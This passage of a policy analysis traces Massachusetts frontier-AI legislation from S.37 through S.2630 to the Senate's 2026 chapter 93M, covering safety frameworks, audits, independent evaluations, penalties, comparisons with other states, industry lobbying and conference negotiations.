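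On the day of the hearing, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, submitted a more general objection, *Bills Related to Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Mittelsteadt, 2025), which names no particular bill. He accepted that transparency can make products safer, but only if the information is clear and consistent. He argued that AI has no agreed definition and that tests of AI systems become obsolete almost as soon as they appear, so Massachusetts would measure different things from other states, and consumers would misread the results or ignore them. In Fall River, on the Rhode Island border, the same service might carry an "AI" label on one block and no such label a few streets away.

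The label example does not fit S.37. The bill's threshold depends on computing power and cost, and its reports are more useful to the attorney general and experts than to shoppers. Developers also choose their own tests and must review their protocols every year, so the law would not require them to use an outdated benchmark. But this flexibility strengthens the other half of his objection, because if two developers test for the same danger in different ways, nobody can easily compare their results, even within Massachusetts.

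Mittelsteadt also warned that heavy regulation could keep out AI that saves lives, and gave driverless cars and cyber defense as examples. S.37 would rarely affect driverless cars. But its ban on unreasonable risk might delay the release of a model that can find security flaws for defenders, because the model can also find them for attackers.

### The redraft, S.2630

On September 29, 2025, 18 days after the hearing, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). On October 16 the Massachusetts committee replaced S.37 with a new draft, S.2630. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (S.2630, 2025) keeps Finegold's title, but it would add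 a chapter to the General Laws called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the same name as the California law.

| | S.37 | S.2630 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Changes to the threshold | By the technology secretary | By the Legislature, on the attorney general's advice |
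| Safety document | Protocol, before training | Published framework, with no deadline before training |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, unless the developer's own framework contains one |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Compliance audit | Every year | No |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
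| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of computing costs, then 15 percent | $1 million per violation |
| State support for AI | Trust fund | The same trust fund, plus a plan for a public computing cluster |

S.2630 mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large frontier developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in these reports and regularly send the attorney general summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The bill also prohibits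 false statements about catastrophic risk, a stronger version of a rule in S.37.

S.2630 follows SB 53 as closely as S.37 followed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the same duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and BillTrack50 (2025) gives the same maximum penalty of $1 million. The main differences are that incident reports go to the attorney general instead of California's Office of Emergency Services, CalCompute becomes MassCompute, and the trust fund from S.37 remains, including its reference to the secretary of elder affairs. The committee also left in a sentence that lets employees use "the hotline described in this section", although the section describes no hotline.

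This copying is the best reply to Mittelsteadt and Mahoney, because a company could use nearly the same documents in both states. The company would still have to report incidents to two offices, and the laws could come to differ if California amended its version.

But S.2630 dropped much of the protection in S.37. If hackers stole a frontier model from its developer, S.37 would require a report within 72 hours, provided the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under S.2630, the theft itself counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, when a warning would be much less useful.

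The revenue threshold also creates a gap. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could train a frontier model without being a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it for failing to do either, because the bill's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. S.37 would have covered the same startup based on its spending. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

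Finegold was a member of the committee, according to BillTrack50's *Massachusetts Joint Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity Committee*. The vote was unanimous and bipartisan. Senator Michael Moore's press release, *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), says only that the draft follows California's new law, and does not explain why the draft drops the audits or the ban on dangerous releases. The release presents MassCompute as the bill's main purpose and calls it a permanent board that would help write AI regulations. In the bill's text, MassCompute is a proposed public computing cluster, which a 14-member consortium would plan if the Legislature provided the money. The attorney general would consult MassCompute on regulations.

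Business opposition to state rules continued after the change of model. In January 2026 James Rooney, head of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, warned against "hasty overregulation" and called for federal rules instead, the State House News Service (2026) reported. By then S.2630 was with Senate Ways and Means, where the committee had sent it the day it appeared.

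## The AI rules in the Senate's 2026 economic development bill

In July 2026 the Senate Ways and Means Committee, which had held S.2630 since October, put a revised version of that bill's frontier-model rules into a much larger bill that authorizes borrowing for economic development. Governor Healey had proposed the larger bill without AI safeguards, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The House did not add any, although the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have inserted a chapter with the same title as the one in S.2630. The House passed its $561 million version 148–2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026).

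*Senate No. 3178*, the committee's text, would add chapter 93M, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to the General Laws. It corrects a weakness of S.2630 by counting the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone gets hurt. It also raises the maximum fine for repeat violations from $1 million to $3 million. The committee was more cautious about outside audits. A nine-member commission would have studied whether to require them and reported by March 1, 2027.

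The Senate acted before the study was done, taking up amendment 471 from Senator Michael Rush. The amendment, published as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), deletes the commission and requires risk reports, compliance audits and independent evaluations. It also moves the new chapter's start date up from January 1, 2028, to July 1, 2027. Senators passed the $575.4 million package just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S.3228* (2026) identifies the passed version as S.3178 reprinted with the Senate's amendments.

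Finegold filed S.37, which the committee turned into S.2630, and he has argued publicly for the Senate's rules. But the evaluations, the most unusual part of the package, come from Rush's amendment and appear in neither of the earlier bills. Calling Finegold the sponsor of the AI provisions, as Mendelsohn (2026) does in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, can therefore overstate his role.

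### Coverage and published documents

The chapter keeps S.2630's thresholds for frontier models and large frontier developers, and Rush's amendment does not change them. The 10^26 operations for a frontier model include any later fine-tuning, and the $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer includes its affiliates' revenue. Nothing in the chapter limits it to companies based in Massachusetts.

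Catastrophic risk again means a risk of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

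Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover dangers from models that the company uses only internally, and the possibility that a model could automate AI research and so make other risks harder to monitor.

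The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons "not less than 30 days after" the change. Read literally, this requires the company to wait at least 30 days before publishing. The drafters presumably meant "within 30 days".

The bill keeps S.2630's requirements for a transparency report with each new model and for summaries of internal risks to the attorney general, normally every three months.

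Rush's amendment adds a more demanding document, the risk report, which a large developer must update at least every 180 days. The report covers the company's released models and any internal model that is materially more capable than those. The company must describe the threats it tracks, its safeguards, and the risk that remains after them, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Each update must also compare the level of risk with that in the previous report.

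### Compliance audits and independent evaluations

The amendment requires two kinds of outside review. In an annual compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the chapter's other publication rules, and examines internal controls, such as whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority. An independent evaluation assesses how dangerous the models are, separately from the developer's own guidelines.

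Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release any model that cannot design a biological weapon on its own. The developer could follow this rule and pass its compliance audit, but an evaluator could still report that the rule is too lax, because a model that helps a trained biologist with the hardest steps is already dangerous.

The evaluator must assess every type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. It must also review the latest risk report, judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and state any disagreement with the report's conclusions. A developer may divide the work among several evaluators if together they cover all of it.

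Evaluators get access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable frontier models, and the developer must give reasonable answers to their questions. The developer can require evaluators to work on its premises and can restrict what they copy or write down. These limits protect trade secrets but could make it hard for an evaluator to repeat a test or check a result later.

Auditors and evaluators must not depend financially on the developer or be under its control. Before taking a job, they must certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose their funding sources and other recent work for the developer. Unless the state arranges other funding, the developer chooses and pays them. It cannot tie the payment to the result, but it can hire someone else next time. The fees might also make a small evaluator with one big client too financially dependent on the developer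 to qualify.

The publication rules give evaluators more freedom than auditors. An auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. An evaluator must publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it, and the developer must link to it. Both kinds of report may be redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

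### One developer's first year

The bill's starting dates are inconsistent. Chapter 93M takes effect on July 1, 2027, but the duties to hire auditors and evaluators begin on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The most workable reading is that no company can qualify before the definition takes effect. A company already above the thresholds would then qualify on July 1, and its duties would begin 180 days later, on December 28, 2027. Its first risk report would be due the same day.

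The calendar below shows the dates for a company that does everything, including each evaluation, on the last permitted day.

| Latest date | What is due |
|---|---|
| December 28, 2027 | First risk report |
| January 27, 2028 | First evaluation, 30 days after the report |
| May 26, 2028 | Second evaluation, 120 days after the first |
| June 25, 2028 | Second risk report, 180 days after the first |
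| July 25, 2028 | Third evaluation, 30 days after the second report |
| November 22, 2028 | Fourth evaluation, 120 days after the third |
| December 22, 2028 | Third risk report |
| December 27, 2028 | First compliance audit |

This schedule requires four evaluations in the first year, with a fifth due by January 21, 2029. Press reports describe a review every four months, which would mean only three. The extra evaluation arises because the two schedules have different intervals. In May, the evaluator would review a risk report that was five months old and due for replacement in a month, and the next evaluation would follow after only 60 days.

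A company could avoid this by updating its risk report every 120 days and having an evaluation 30 days after each update. It would then need three evaluations in the year, but would have to write one more risk report. The conference committee could get the same result by putting both duties on a single 120-day or 180-day schedule.

Evaluations might also begin before the state has settled who is qualified to do them. The attorney general has a year from the act's effective date to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators. The plan would also include exploring a licensing system and, if the Legislature appropriates money, funding new evaluation organizations. The attorney general may rate evaluators on their methods and their record of finding problems. Ratings could discourage developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but they depend on a track record, which no evaluator will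 have in the first year.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and the attorney general

The chapter protects the same narrow group of employees as S.2630, those responsible for critical safety risks. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the chapter to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also have an internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

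If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Rush's amendment also prohibits discrimination against "any person" who has made a disclosure under the chapter. That might help contractors, but the clause that protects reporting covers only those employees, so contractors have less protection than they would have had under S.37.

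The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are the same as in S.2630. The attorney general can write regulations, must recommend changes to the thresholds every year, and can sue large frontier developers for civil penalties.

Rush's amendment does not change the maximum fines. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it would be trivial for the largest developers.

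The amendment also does not update the list of violations that carry a fine, which covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. A developer that skipped its audit could be liable because it would fail to publish the audit report. But the evaluator publishes the evaluation, so a developer that never hired one could argue that it had to publish only a link to a report that does not exist, a gap that one added clause would close.

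Ryan reported that an alarming evaluation would not allow the state to stop a model. But the chapter prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An evaluator's findings could help the attorney general show that a reassuring risk report was misleading. A developer that repeated its reassurance after a critical evaluation would also find it harder to claim good faith.

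### Comparison with Illinois and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Senate bill would give Massachusetts the same core requirements. The states differ more on whether someone outside the company must check its work.

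Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual third-party audit of whether developers follow their own safety guidelines and make the legally required disclosures. These audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Massachusetts compliance audit is similar, so one auditor could probably do much of the work for both states. Illinois has no counterpart to the Massachusetts bill's separate evaluations, which Ryan described as a first for a US state.

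New York's RAISE Act has neither. *Show Your Work*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the act lost its audit requirement during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill anyway.

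The NYU Stern Center considered the industry groups' argument weak, but the argument is stronger against the Massachusetts evaluations. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with a written framework, but an evaluator has to judge how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster that has never happened. Two competent evaluators might disagree widely, and the attorney general's standards may come too late for the first round. These problems are a better reason to fund evaluators early and expect uneven reports at first than to have no evaluations, since developers already make the same uncertain judgments about their own products.

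### The dispute between the AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google oppose it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described the dispute as being about the evaluations. OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and Finegold on August 18 and 19, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

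Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistent state laws would cause confusion without improving safety. He compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers fear.

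The bill's text only partly supports the warning about cybersecurity. Evaluations follow a calendar and are not a condition of release, so a developer could release a defensive model the day after one evaluation and have it tested in the next. The only document due at release is the transparency report, which is familiar to developers from Illinois's disclosure rules and California's law. Frequent evaluations would still take up the time of the specialists who prepare releases, though this burden is modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A company might also hold back a model to avoid a bad public report, but the rules are partly meant to have that effect.

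Fowler's complaint about inconsistency is more convincing. If several states set their own evaluation schedules, a developer could face a dozen reviews a year that test for the same dangers in different ways. Massachusetts could reduce this problem by accepting evaluations done for other states, but the chapter has no clause allowing it.

Anthropic's Brian Peters defended the proposal at an Axios event in Boston on September 29, 2026. "AI companies should not be grading their own homework," he said (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks an Illinois audit is enough, because that audit lets the company set the standard it has to meet. Peters also wanted the government to be able to "step in and do something" when a company's claims prove false. The Senate text provides little beyond fines for misleading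 statements.

Finegold, the bill's best-known advocate, spoke at the same event, which Anthropic sponsored. This connection is relevant when weighing Anthropic's praise for the bill, but it does not show that the company shaped his views, since he had filed the stricter S.37 more than a year and a half earlier.

### Finegold on state and federal rules

At the event, Finegold said states should not be the ones pursuing AI legislation, "but the federal government is not doing anything", so Massachusetts and other states would "continue to step forward until there's a federal law in place". He said the Senate bill included independent audits and safety checks, and that the state could have both a "robust AI economy" and adequate guardrails.

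Finegold has preferred federal rules since at least July 2023, when he feared that a patchwork of state laws would make chatbots almost impossible to regulate. By September 2025 he accepted state action but wanted Massachusetts to align its law with those of other states. The bill he now defends goes further than any other state's law. The change is understandable after three years without a federal law, but it makes him vulnerable to OpenAI's objection, which is close to the one he raised in 2023.

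The Senate text also defers to Congress less than his words suggest. A developer could satisfy the rules on incident reports by following a federal standard that the attorney general had approved as equivalent or stricter, but the text has no such option for the risk reports, audits or evaluations. The chapter also has no expiration date, so if Congress passed a weaker law that did not override state rules, Massachusetts would keep its own until the Legislature repealed them.

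In December 2025 President Donald Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Massachusetts can still act, but the new chapter could face a lawsuit. Finegold's argument is strongest against this kind of federal action, which would remove state safeguards without replacing them.

### The conference committee

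The House rejected the Senate's version, and on July 30 both chambers appointed negotiators: Senators Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant, and Representatives Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter. Because the House text has no frontier rules, the House negotiators can offer to accept the Senate's in exchange for concessions on anything else in the package, such as borrowing for robotics research or the Senate's changes to a voter-approved tax rebate law. The six could also agree on weaker frontier rules, such as an annual audit like the one in Illinois.

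July 31 used to be the practical deadline for such a bill in an election year. New rules let the chambers hold formal sessions after that date to vote on conference bills, as Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. This matters for a package that authorizes borrowing, because borrowing needs a recorded two-thirds vote in each chamber. The new rules also removed the pressure to finish in the summer.

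On November 17, House Majority Leader Michael Moran said he did not expect the Legislature to finish all 13 outstanding bills, Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations*. The economic development talks were still unresolved on December 3, when 12 bills remained. Mendelsohn reported that Michlewitz, who chairs House Ways and Means, said lawmakers might not finish them all, while Rodrigues, his Senate counterpart, was optimistic. Unless both chambers pass a negotiated bill by the end of the session on January 5, 2027, the AI rules will expire with the rest of the package, and supporters will have to refile them in the new session.
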